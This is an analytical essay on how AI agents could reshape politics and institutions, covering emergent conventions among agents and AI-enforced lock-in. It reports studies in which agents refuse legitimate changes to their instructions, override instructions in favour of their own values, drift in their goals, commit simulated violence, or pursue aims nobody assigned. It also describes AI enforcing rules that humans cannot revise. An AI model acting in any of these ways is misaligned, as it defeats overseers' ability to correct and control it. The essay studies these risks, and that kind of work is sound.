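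Campaigns can reach more voters by having agents start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange texts with voters. Most people may ignore these messages, and rival agents may cancel each other out. But if both sides depended on the same few AI companies, those companies could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models would generate arguments for.

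### Lobbying and mass comments

Lobbying is closer to the conditions in which AI persuaded people best. Unlike voters, legislators and officials have to read political arguments, and a good lobbyist will answer every objection. An agent could send each of 500 legislators a long, individual case and reply within seconds at any hour. Officials may be harder to persuade than voters, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Neither study tested persuasion on professional politicians, who also have party loyalties and donors to consider.

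Public consultations are easier to overwhelm. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with automated software. Chatbots can now write a different, plausible letter for each invented person.

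Suppose an agency's staff need ten minutes to read a comment. Six thousand comments would take 1,000 hours, which a small team can manage. Six million would take a million hours, a year's work for more than 500 people. The agency would probably use AI to sort and summarise them, and the AI would then influence which arguments officials saw. A large volume of comments could therefore produce agenda control even if nobody had planned it. Checking that commenters were real people would not stop a company from helping a million of them send letters they had barely read.

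Agents could also help people who now have no voice in these decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that personal agents could explain long lists of ballot measures and help governments respond to what citizens want. A nurse who works nights can't attend a planning hearing, but her agent could tell her that a bus route was at risk and send the council her objection. Even if the agent stated her views correctly, her influence would depend on whether the council treated her objection differently from mass-generated letters.

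### Whether people would resist

The arguments for a gradual loss of power describe how people lose influence but include little about how they might resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He accepts that both describe feedback between the economy, politics and culture, but objects that they include only feedback that makes the loss worse and leave out feedback that would counter it, such as layoffs that anger voters until a government restricts automation.

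Jedlička expects organised conflict. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might defend those companies, while people who had lost work or freedom might form movements against them. Conflict could begin before AI became very powerful, because people act on what they expect. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in which the anticipation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect or even stop AI development.

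This criticism is strongest against the refitting step, in which institutions adapt to agents without much opposition. It also weakens the claim that the loss would be worldwide and permanent. Jedlička points out that the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and labour protections, so they are unlikely to follow the same path. A country that kept people in its public offices would also show other countries that they had a choice, unless competition with more automated rivals forced it to replace those people.

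The criticism does little to weaken the first step, dominance, because agents could do most of the work even in a country full of protesters. It also doesn't refute the argument that automation reduces people's leverage, and resistance depends on that leverage. A strike by people who produce 60 per cent of a country's output can force a government to negotiate, but a strike by people who produce 5 per cent may not.

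Jedlička's examples show that resistance may not succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s had little lasting effect on mechanisation. He argues that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may organise better, and cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. He also accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that citizens could gradually lose power for years before any revolt began.

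Jedlička does not work out when resistance would succeed, so his account is as untested as the models he criticises. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a more specific mechanism for the loss of power, in which visible crises draw money and experts away from long-term planning, governments hand more decisions to AI to save time, and officials lose the ability to challenge those decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. The simulated mechanisms reinforce one another in the way that Jedlička finds implausible. A real government might face an election after the first serious failure, and a candidate could win it by promising to rehire the experts.

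## Rules that AI agents develop among themselves

On Arthur's imaginary island, drivers settled on one side of the road without anyone choosing it for them. AI agents can develop conventions in the same way. A convention is a rule that each participant follows because the others do. Agents that trade for people could settle on conventions about payment terms or whom to trust that no person proposed or voted on.

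### How a convention forms without a designer

Researchers use the naming game to study how these rules form. Two agents each pick a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent then plays with other partners, remembering only its last few rounds. Nobody rewards agreement across the whole population, but it can still emerge because an agent that has just matched on a name tends to try it again with its next partner.

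Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play this game, usually in groups of 24 agents with a list of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each saw a record of its last five meetings. The instructions did not mention a wider population. At first several letters were about equally popular, then one quickly became dominant. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agreed at a similar speed.

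Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. In one test, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. With no history, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third meeting, they picked it 56 per cent of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to past meetings. An agent that had tried M, then Q, and failed to match both times went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had failed with Q, then M, went back to Q in only 45 per cent. M therefore produced more matches, which led more agents to use it.

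A developer who tested one agent at a time would miss this bias. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction could also amplify or override preferences that agents already had individually, and that the effect depended on group size.

To test how firmly conventions held, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other name. With one model, a single committed agent among 48 (2 per cent) was enough to overturn a convention, while with another it took 67 per cent. Comparable experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25 per cent. Conventions that a population favoured were harder to overturn, and Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the one they disfavoured without any committed agents.

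### How connections between agents matter

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other, but in practice an agent may deal mainly with a few regular partners or through a busy marketplace. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks to see how such patterns of contact change the results. To limit the cost of simulating so many agents, they used tables of how often each of four models picks each word after a given history, instead of running a language model for every choice.

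The network, which determined which agents could meet, rarely changed the word they settled on. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, agents settled on the same word in most runs on every network. In one of the exceptions, large populations of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" if everyone could meet, but 100,000 agents with four fixed partners each always settled on "he". Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks, up to twelve times as long.

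How agents were connected mattered much more for overturning a convention. On a network where a few hubs had many partners, the median share of committed agents needed was 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and 35 per cent when they occupied the least connected positions. For most models, fewer scattered agents were also needed on networks than in populations where everyone could meet, so the earlier experiments may overstate how secure conventions are.

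A company that ran the busiest marketplaces could thus impose a new convention on everyone else with very few agents. A regulator could likewise remove a harmful convention by persuading a few large platforms. Ordinary participants with few connections would find it much harder to do either. But these simulations used two equally good words, whereas people would want to overturn a convention because another was better.

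### Why a worse rule can persist

Suppose agents share a payment convention that is worth 1 to each side in every deal. A better convention would be worth 1.5, but a deal fails and is worth nothing if the two sides use different ones. If a share *p* of an agent's partners has switched, the new convention earns it 1.5*p* on average and the old one earns 1 − *p*. Switching pays only if

1.5*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.4.

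If 30 per cent of an agent's partners have switched, the agent gets 0.45 from the new convention and 0.7 from the old one. It will stay with the old one, and agents that switched early will do better by switching back. Even if the new convention were worth twice as much as the old one, a third of partners would have to switch before it was worthwhile for others to follow.

An agent that can use both conventions may escape this trap. Suppose supporting both reduces its payoff by 0.05 per deal. Before that reduction, it gets 1.5 from deals with agents that also support both and 1 from deals with everyone else, so adding the new convention is worthwhile once more than 10 per cent of its partners support both. Software can often support two data formats with little extra work, so agents may rarely get stuck with a bad format. They could still get stuck on questions that need a single answer,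 such as whether the buyer or the seller pays when a parcel goes missing.

Language models may also follow a majority when they gain nothing by it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory and earned no points. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent picked the first opinion closely followed the formula

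P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The agent's own preference is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent picks its preferred opinion 69 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 4 per cent of the time when they all disagree with it. A large population can therefore keep an opinion that most of its members would reject if the group were evenly split. With β at 2, this can happen only if h is below about 0.27, because above that the population drifts back to its preferred opinion.

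The experiments showed both patterns. On a question about gender policy, 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 always reached the same answer when they started evenly split, but nearly always reached the opposite answer when 90 per cent of them started with it. Adding 35 stubborn agents also moved the group to the opposite answer, and the group kept that answer after those agents were removed. On energy policy, the group returned to its original view even after the researchers had added and removed 225 stubborn agents. Gemma populations could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for the ChatGPT model.

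These agents saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments, and answered with little or no reasoning. An agent that lost money under a bad convention would have more reason to resist it. But De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because more capable models have tended to follow majorities more closely.

### What could entrench agents' conventions

Agents that remember more of the past take longer to adopt a new convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes a simulation in which each agent adopts whichever convention it has seen more often among its neighbours, counting the present step and the earlier steps it remembers. If all its neighbours switch at once, an agent without memory follows immediately, while an agent that remembers nine earlier steps switches only after seeing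 the new convention for six steps.

Longer memory can also preserve disagreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with 16 agents each. In networks with more centralised or clustered connections, agents with longer memories settled sooner, but often with several rival conventions still in use. Written instructions could last longer than any agent's memory. If a company's agents share a file containing the instruction "refuse suppliers without a digital certificate", an agent that starts work next year will follow that rule without having dealt with the suppliers that prompted it.

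A convention could also persist through training. If agents published many contracts online that require payment within seven days, developers might train later models on those contracts. The new models could then treat seven days as normal, even if the developers had erased every earlier agent's memory. This is plausible, but the naming-game experiments do not test it, because the models in them are never trained on one another's output.

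Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same errors, all three will miss it in one case in ten. Törnberg therefore warns that agreement among supposedly separate agents may be weak evidence that they are right.

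Copying agents gives owners a fast way to change or protect a convention. If 1,000 agents use the old payment convention, an owner can raise the new convention's share to 40 per cent by adding 667 copies of an agent that uses it. An owner who profits from the old convention could keep the new one's share below 40 per cent by adding copies of an agent that uses the old one.

The effect of copying depends partly on what status an institution gives the copies. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules, which treated a copy as a new supplier with its own account, as extra capacity licensed from the original's owner, or as a successor that shared the original's duties. The agents did identical work each time, but the rules changed who owed the work and who received the payment. A marketplace that gives every member a vote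 would also have to decide whether 667 copies have 667 votes or one.

Finally, people may build other software around a convention. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a system whose users run agents independently across the internet. By March 2026, its public registry had received more than 10,700 add-ons. If thousands of add-ons rely on a certain message format, changing it will break them, even if every agent could switch overnight. Ruan argues that people should design institutions for agents before the agents' social patterns become difficult to change. There may still be time, since only about 12 per cent of the 770,000 agents registered on the social network Moltbook were active when researchers studied it. Ruan proposes blockchain-based enforcement and works for a blockchain foundation, which may have an interest in that remedy.

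### Why they might be easier to undo

A developer can change all of its agents at once, which no government can do with its citizens. If one company ran every agent in the payment example, a single update could switch them all to the new convention, and none would lose by switching early. The company could also retrain a model to remove a bad habit, or roll its agents back to a copy saved before the habit formed.

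It could also test the new rule beforehand. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which rules on matters such as communication and the order of moves changed the collective outcome, even though the agents' identities, preferences and payoff instructions stayed the same. A legislature cannot run the same country twice to compare two tax laws, but the paper notes that such comparisons are easy to run with agents.

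These advantages are much weaker if no single party controls the agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that many real tasks involve agents from several organisations, such as a buyer's and a seller's. Suppose five companies each run a fifth of the agents in the payment example. If one company switches alone, its agents' earnings fall from 1 per deal to 0.3. Even if three switch together, their agents earn only 0.9, so at least four must switch together to be better off immediately. They could probably agree on a date to switch, unless too many of them profited from the old convention.

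Rolling an agent back to an earlier state may also leave a convention's effects in place. If a company restores an agent on Friday to its Monday state, the agent loses its memory of the 400 contracts it signed in between, but its customers still hold them. Gurney and Morstatter list how to treat rollback among the open questions for agent institutions.

Replacing the model may not be enough either. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement in which a permanent ledger recorded the agents' duties and checked everything they tried to do. They reset agents in the middle of tasks, fed them false information and replaced all of them with agents running on a language model. Productivity changed greatly, but the duties survived because the ledger held them. The ledger also rejected every false claim of finished work.

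The persistence was useful here, and the designers had chosen the rules. But if agents had entered a harmful convention in such a ledger, retraining them would not have removed it. Someone would also have needed authority to change the ledger. The experiment did not include agents that tried to get around the ledger, so the rules might be less durable against capable agents that did.

### What agents added in simulated societies

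Several simulations from 2026 gave agents more freedom than the naming game did. In each, the designers supplied some rules and the agents developed others, and the models' training influenced what the agents proposed and how they behaved.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns differed only in the language models that ran the agents. The researchers supplied the agents' roles, a constitution that banned acts such as theft and arson, and a town hall where proposals needed 70 per cent approval. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

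| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 58 proposals, 98 per cent of votes in favour, no crimes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Few proposals, much violence and arson, all dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate voting, crimes rising throughout |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes on any proposal, little violence |
| A mix of all four | 3 | Many divided votes, crimes rising and then levelling off |

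The designers of the Claude town built its town hall, so the voting there does not show that agents invent democracy. The high approval rate may not show much deliberation either. Akkil and colleagues treat rates above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping, though they add that the large number of votes suggests real engagement.

The agents supplied the content of their proposals. In the mixed town, survivors planned to add a new member called Lux and passed a "Seventh Node Welcome Protocol" to welcome it. The town hall marked the plan as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

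The formal rules were the same in every town, so differences in training presumably explain much of the contrast between the towns. But training can't explain all of it, because agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents with the same model elsewhere. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that nothing enforced the rules in these runs. The results therefore show how agents behave under unenforced rules, and enforcement might have made the towns more alike.

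In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) made it easier to separate the agents' rules from the designers'. They created 24 small worlds, each with six agents that had to earn energy by solving computer-security puzzles. The designers supplied the work, a way to transfer energy, and elections, but gave no instructions on how to trade or campaign. Agents began to make loans, support others that were running out of energy, and promise access to work in exchange for votes.

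These practices depended heavily on what the designers had made scarce. In an extra world with no paid work, agents exchanged 83 messages but never transferred any energy. In six worlds where the election winner could assign the puzzles, Zhang and Shang counted ten promises of access to work, four of which agents kept, and three trades of votes for access. They found neither in six worlds where winners had only a title. Giving winners real power also made the agents more unequal, although fewer puzzles went unassigned and agents spent less time shut out of work.

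When Zhang and Shang made energy purely symbolic, so that no agent could die from lack of it, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds. Agents still competed for office and sought control over who could work, making 36 promises of access to work.

Loans and vote trading are also common in the human writing that developers train language models on, so the agents may have been repeating what they had learned. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments that tell an agent it is in a "public goods game", which it probably recognises from its training data. It also describes a donation game that Vallinder and Hughes ran in 2025, in which cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. Rules that agents copy from people can still become entrenched, but people may find them easier to anticipate.

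In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery wrote rules as short computer programs and voted on whether to put them into effect. The rules could use only the kinds of action that the designers allowed, including fining agents for overfishing, moving resources between them and expelling a member. When fish were plentiful, making rules raised the group's chance of surviving intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed all five, it gave no advantage.

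In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet. By their criteria, one would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and lasting interaction on a large scale. The naming-game experiments use nearly identical agents, and many market studies use only two agents. Moltbook is large enough, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the agents' behaviour comes from their users' instructions. Some evidence does come from settings other than simulations. In a company's July 2026 evaluation, agents formed shared conventions and pursued aims that nobody had assigned.

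These studies give good evidence that agents can form conventions and add rules to a system people have built. They are much weaker evidence of lock-in, because most lasted only days or weeks of simulated time, and nobody outside the experiments depended on the results.

### Törnberg's case for designing institutions

Törnberg argues that researchers should design institutions for agents deliberately, because training each agent to behave well does not ensure that they will behave well as a group. He also doubts that human institutions will work unchanged for agents. A merchant who cheats may lose her reputation for life, but the owner of a cheating agent can replace it with a copy under a new name. He would therefore hold a lasting operator, either a person or an organisation, responsible for each agent, and keep records of what the agent did and which model it used.

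He proposes seven principles and illustrates them with scientific research done by agents:

- **Reciprocal contributions:** anyone who submits papers must also review other people's.
- **Accountable authority:** editors keep their position only if they perform well, and authors can appeal.
- **Separate functions:** one process judges whether a finding is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves.
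- **Independent views:** reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record their judgments before seeing one another's.
- **Criticism and correction:** agents earn rewards for repeating experiments and finding mistakes, and the journal can revise the standing of a published claim.
- **Human direction:** people set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue the goals.
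- **Learning:** people compare different rules in experiments and revise those that work badly.

Törnberg has applied some of these principles in MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that he designed and runs. Its constitution is a machine-readable document with numbered versions, and the journal publicly logs activities and decisions. A reader could therefore look up when a rule changed, which is not possible for conventions that develop from habit, because nobody records when that happens.

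He presents the principles as hypotheses and names several ways they could fail. Agents might write superficial reviews to earn credits, or trade favourable reviews with each other, and editors promoted for past performance might entrench themselves. Informal conventions could also defeat the written rules. The five simulated towns also suggest that rules that work for one model may fail badly for another. If so, designers would have to repeat their tests for each new model.

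### How agents' rules come to bind people

A rule that suits agents can burden people who have to use the same institution. Suppose a journal requires anyone who submits a paper to write three reviews first. An agent writes them in minutes, but a researcher who needs five hours for each must spend 15 hours before she can submit. The rule doesn't affect her if the journal accepts only agents' work, but if everyone in her field starts looking there for results, she must either do the reviews or get an agent to do them.

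A convention between agents can also bind people who never see it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is told by its firm to get a good deal but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim is scored, so nobody can work out from the payoffs what the two agents will come to regard as fair. Suppose thousands of such agents settle on payment within seven days. A shopkeeper who still buys by telephone is then told that seven days is the standard term, although no law requires it and no supplier decided on it. She could ask for thirty days, but a supplier whose software now handles only the standard term would have to process her order by hand.

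Having her own agent may not give a shopkeeper any more say. She can tell it to insist on thirty days, but if most suppliers' agents reject unusual terms, it will report that it could not buy the goods. She and the suppliers might all prefer thirty days and still keep the shorter term, because none of them gains by changing it alone. Stores and payment firms could strengthen the convention by building it into the protocols that agents use to pay and prove their identity. A trade association could coordinate a change if it noticed the problem, but its members may not know that their agents have a convention.

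## How long AI-enforced institutions could last and what would keep them revisable

Suppliers who insist on payment within seven days can switch to thirty if enough of them agree. They could not if AI systems enforced the seven-day rule and could stop anyone from changing it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that institutions of this kind could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

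They claim only that such institutions would be feasible, not that anyone will build them. They call a feature of the world "locked in" once much of the uncertainty about its long-run future is gone. This definition is broader than being unable to leave, so a society could be locked in even if all its members were content.

### Memory, loyalty and force

For an institution to last, whoever runs it has to know what it is for. Writing preserves only part of what people meant, so readers of the Bible can't find out what its writers would have thought of a new technology. The founders of a future institution could instead store an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with them and could judge new ones as they would have.

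Copying would protect this AI from damage. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, and at the end of the year a program restores every copy to whatever most of them contain. Over a century, the chance of losing the original content is 63 per cent with one copy, about 3 per cent with three, and about 0.1 per cent with five. The copies have to be in different places, because a single flood could otherwise damage them all.

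The institution would also need AI that carried out its goals faithfully. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how this might work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In his scenario, a government trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, gives it authority over automated police and soldiers, and keeps copies of the original. As the working AIs learn and change, the government restarts the original to check that the working AIs still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

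Finnveden and colleagues describe further safeguards. The institution could give several fresh copies of an AI the same facts in different orders and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If it feared change enough, it could even halt philosophical research. They think AI reliable enough for this purpose would be easier to build than aligned AI in general, because it would need only human-level ability and a dominant institution could ban cheaper but less trustworthy systems.

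An institution that started with uncontested military and economic power could use force to keep everyone else from interfering. It could run far more loyal AIs than there are people, enough to watch anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction, raise a rival power or escape into space. These AIs could also keep running on nuclear power even if an asteroid impact blocked out the sun and people starved.

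Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about memory and force solid. They are less sure about loyalty, because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI's goals might drift.

### What ended earlier institutions

No government has come close to lasting that long, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove or weaken most of the causes that ended past regimes.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | Effect of AI enforcement |
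|---|---|---|
| Death of leaders | The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed all gods but Aten, and the old religion returned after he died | AI does not age, and copies can replace any that fail |
| Foreign intervention | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | No protection unless the institution is stronger than all outsiders |
| Internal revolt | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI would not join, and could overpower people who did |
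| Social and technological change | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant institution could survive most changes, but some might force it to give up one of its goals |

Removing one of the causes that could end a regime might do little to prolong it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If four independent causes each have a 2 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime will last about 13 years on average. Without one of the causes it will last about 17 years, and without three of them 50. For it to last a million years on average, the total risk of it ending would have to be about one in a million per year.

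Institutions could do great harm without meeting that extremely demanding standard. For example, a regime with a 1 per cent annual risk of ending would still last longer than most of its subjects live.

It might also use the time to become more secure. MacAskill imagines a world government that is likely to hold power for 10 years and uses those years to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each step had a one in ten chance of failing, the government would have a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps, which would take more than 10,000 years. This assumes that each period of security allows the government to secure another twice as long, which is doubtful.

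### Promises that nobody can take back

AI could make a rule permanent even if rulers don't intend to dominate anyone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that AI could let people make commitments they cannot break. Two countries might design their automated armies to obey a treaty, or assign its enforcement to a "treaty bot" that both could inspect. Such commitments would help with the bargaining problem between people and an AI whose power is growing, because neither side would have to rely on the other's future goodwill.

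A treaty enforced by an AI could outlast both sides' wish to keep it. Suppose two countries agree never to build more than 100 power stations each. Forty years later, both need 150 to run desalination plants. Without AI enforcement, their governments would sign a new treaty, but an AI with the goal of enforcing the original text would stop them.

A clause that releases both countries if they agree would make the commitment easier to revise, but a country that expects to become weaker may refuse the clause, because its rival could later threaten it into agreeing. Some commitments also work only if nobody can cancel them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example is a promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country that made the promise. Making a commitment impossible to cancel can make it more credible, but also dangerous if circumstances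 change.

### Whether the AI would stay loyal

Current agents are a weak guide to AGI, but they show where loyalty to an assigned goal can fail. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, then sent messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually abandoned its goal. The seven newer systems they tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to theirs almost perfectly for 30 steps.

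The newer agents did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record. Some continued in the direction GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, only GPT-5.1 did. This is a problem for an institution that relies on restarting trusted copies, because a fresh copy still has to read the files its predecessors left.

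Old records can also make agents resist legitimate changes. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. If a credit cooperative's members voted for a new lending policy, agents like the ones that failed might keep applying the old one even if no one told them to.

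Some drift also has a consistent direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but were much less likely to abandon those values. An institution could correct random errors by having many copies of an agent vote, but voting would not help if all the copies drifted in the same direction.

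Goals may also change when developers replace one model with another. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found that no single safeguard was enough in a simulation of successive models. Better alignment tests reduced both deception and the models' fitness. The paper recommends review by outsiders with no stake in a model's survival, such as a government standards body. An institution that controlled everyone would have no such outsiders.

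### One system or many competing agents

The populations of agents that might dominate markets do not fit this argument well. These agents belong to different owners, run on different models and compete with one another, so they have strong rivals, and nobody can restart all of them from a trusted copy.

Competition does not ensure that people keep their influence, though. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models an AI population that, once people lose control of it, drifts towards its least aligned type unless people keep offering benefits that favour aligned AIs. Mohseni similarly finds that alignment lasts only while someone reliably sanctions misaligned variants. A varied population might therefore keep changing its rules while steadily becoming less useful to people.

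A population of agents can also preserve a norm without a ruler. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) uses evolutionary game theory to study which dispositions survive when agents' preferences can mutate. Simple altruism does not survive, because selfish agents do better. Enforcement that stops after a fixed number of levels also fails, as when agents punish selfishness but tolerate others who don't punish it. Enforcement can last if it is recursive, so that failing to punish is itself punished at every level. This could protect a norm of looking after people, but similar enforcement might also protect a harmful norm.

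In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that one well-aligned system would be safer than many agents, which can collude or race to cut standards and are harder to oversee. They argue that a single system would still have to act among people, companies and other software that adapt to it. If its goals were subtly wrong, no competitor or independent check would limit the damage.

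Their reply is persuasive about mistakes only if the agents are independent enough to make different ones. Competition between states offers less protection than it seems to. MacAskill points out that if defence were much easier than attack, several powers could each lock in their own rules.

### Expiry dates

Rules often survive because repealing them takes effort that nobody wants to make. With an expiry date, a rule ends unless people act to keep it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a period such as 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

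A law that expires after 20 years may last too long if AI agents can change an economy in two years. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computing. Suppose a law ends once the world's total computing since the law took effect reaches 20 times the first year's amount. If computing stays constant, the law lasts 20 years. If computing doubles every year, the law expires during the fifth year. If computing doubles every month, it expires after about 16 months. Legislators who had to reconsider every major law that often might leave the work to AI.

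MacAskill writes that expiry dates helped persuade countries other than the United States to join Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought those into force in 1973. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a Forethought paper he co-wrote, notes that AGI involves higher stakes and more important military uses but still considers the comparison useful.

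Laws that expire unless renewed have a mixed record in the United States. Congress gave the first national bank a 20-year charter and let it lapse in 1811. But when 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act came up for renewal, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Renewal also gives lobbyists a regular chance to end good laws, and businesses find it harder to plan around rules that may lapse.

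An expiry date does nothing about lost skills or equipment. If nobody at the cooperative can judge a loan by hand, its members will renew the automated system every time, whatever they think of it.

### Offices for people and independent models

Reserving some offices for people preserves their skills and their ability to refuse orders. In the earlier example of an unlawful order that passes through 20 officials, the chance that someone refuses is only 10 per cent if obedient software holds 18 of the posts. If the law reserved ten posts for people, the chance would be 40 per cent, but the government would have to pay eight more salaries and would make decisions more slowly.

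One person's refusal can matter a great deal. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed war had begun and wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it.

But reserving a job for people does not necessarily give them authority. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for more than seventy years, which preserved attendants' jobs but gave them no say over the business. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people in the loop need the skill, information and attention to make real decisions. They note that pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can become worse at flying. A lender could guard against a similar loss of skill by having its staff decide 50 randomly chosen loans a year without AI, which would take 200 hours at four hours per loan.

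A different problem arises when every office uses the same model, because whoever controls that model can change every office at once. Using several independent models prevents this. MacAskill recommends that armies buy AI from more than one provider. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues more generally that having several centres of authority spreads veto power and reduces lock-in.

Giving several models a veto can also make bad rules harder to change. Suppose five models from different developers decide independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a corrupt order and an 80 per cent chance of approving a worthwhile reform. If all five must agree, a corrupt order almost never passes, but about two thirds of worthwhile reforms fail. If only three must agree, a corrupt order passes less than 1 per cent of the time and a worthwhile reform passes 94 per cent of the time.

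These figures assume that the models err independently, which is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. AI models trained on much of the same text may share even more errors.

### Rights to leave and to take data along

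A borrower whose only proof of reliability is a repayment record held by one lender cannot easily move to another. A right to take that record with them makes it easier to leave, which reduces the lender's power over them.

Telephone number portability provides some evidence that this works. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone companies. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then reduced their profit margins on toll-free contracts. Even customers who stayed could benefit, because their supplier now had to work harder to keep them.

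Since 2018, European law has let people obtain some of their personal data in a form that software can read. But a repayment record, for example, is useful only if another lender accepts it, so regulators might have to choose a common format, which could become hard to replace. Portable records also put privacy at risk, particularly if someone can trick an agent into handing them over.

Making it easier to leave can also break up useful cooperation, as happened when better alternatives ended the shopkeepers' scheme for covering days off. A right to leave therefore works best against a company or government that has too much power over its members, and less well in a group that depends on its members staying. The right does not help if every lender uses the same rules.

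### Taxes on AI use

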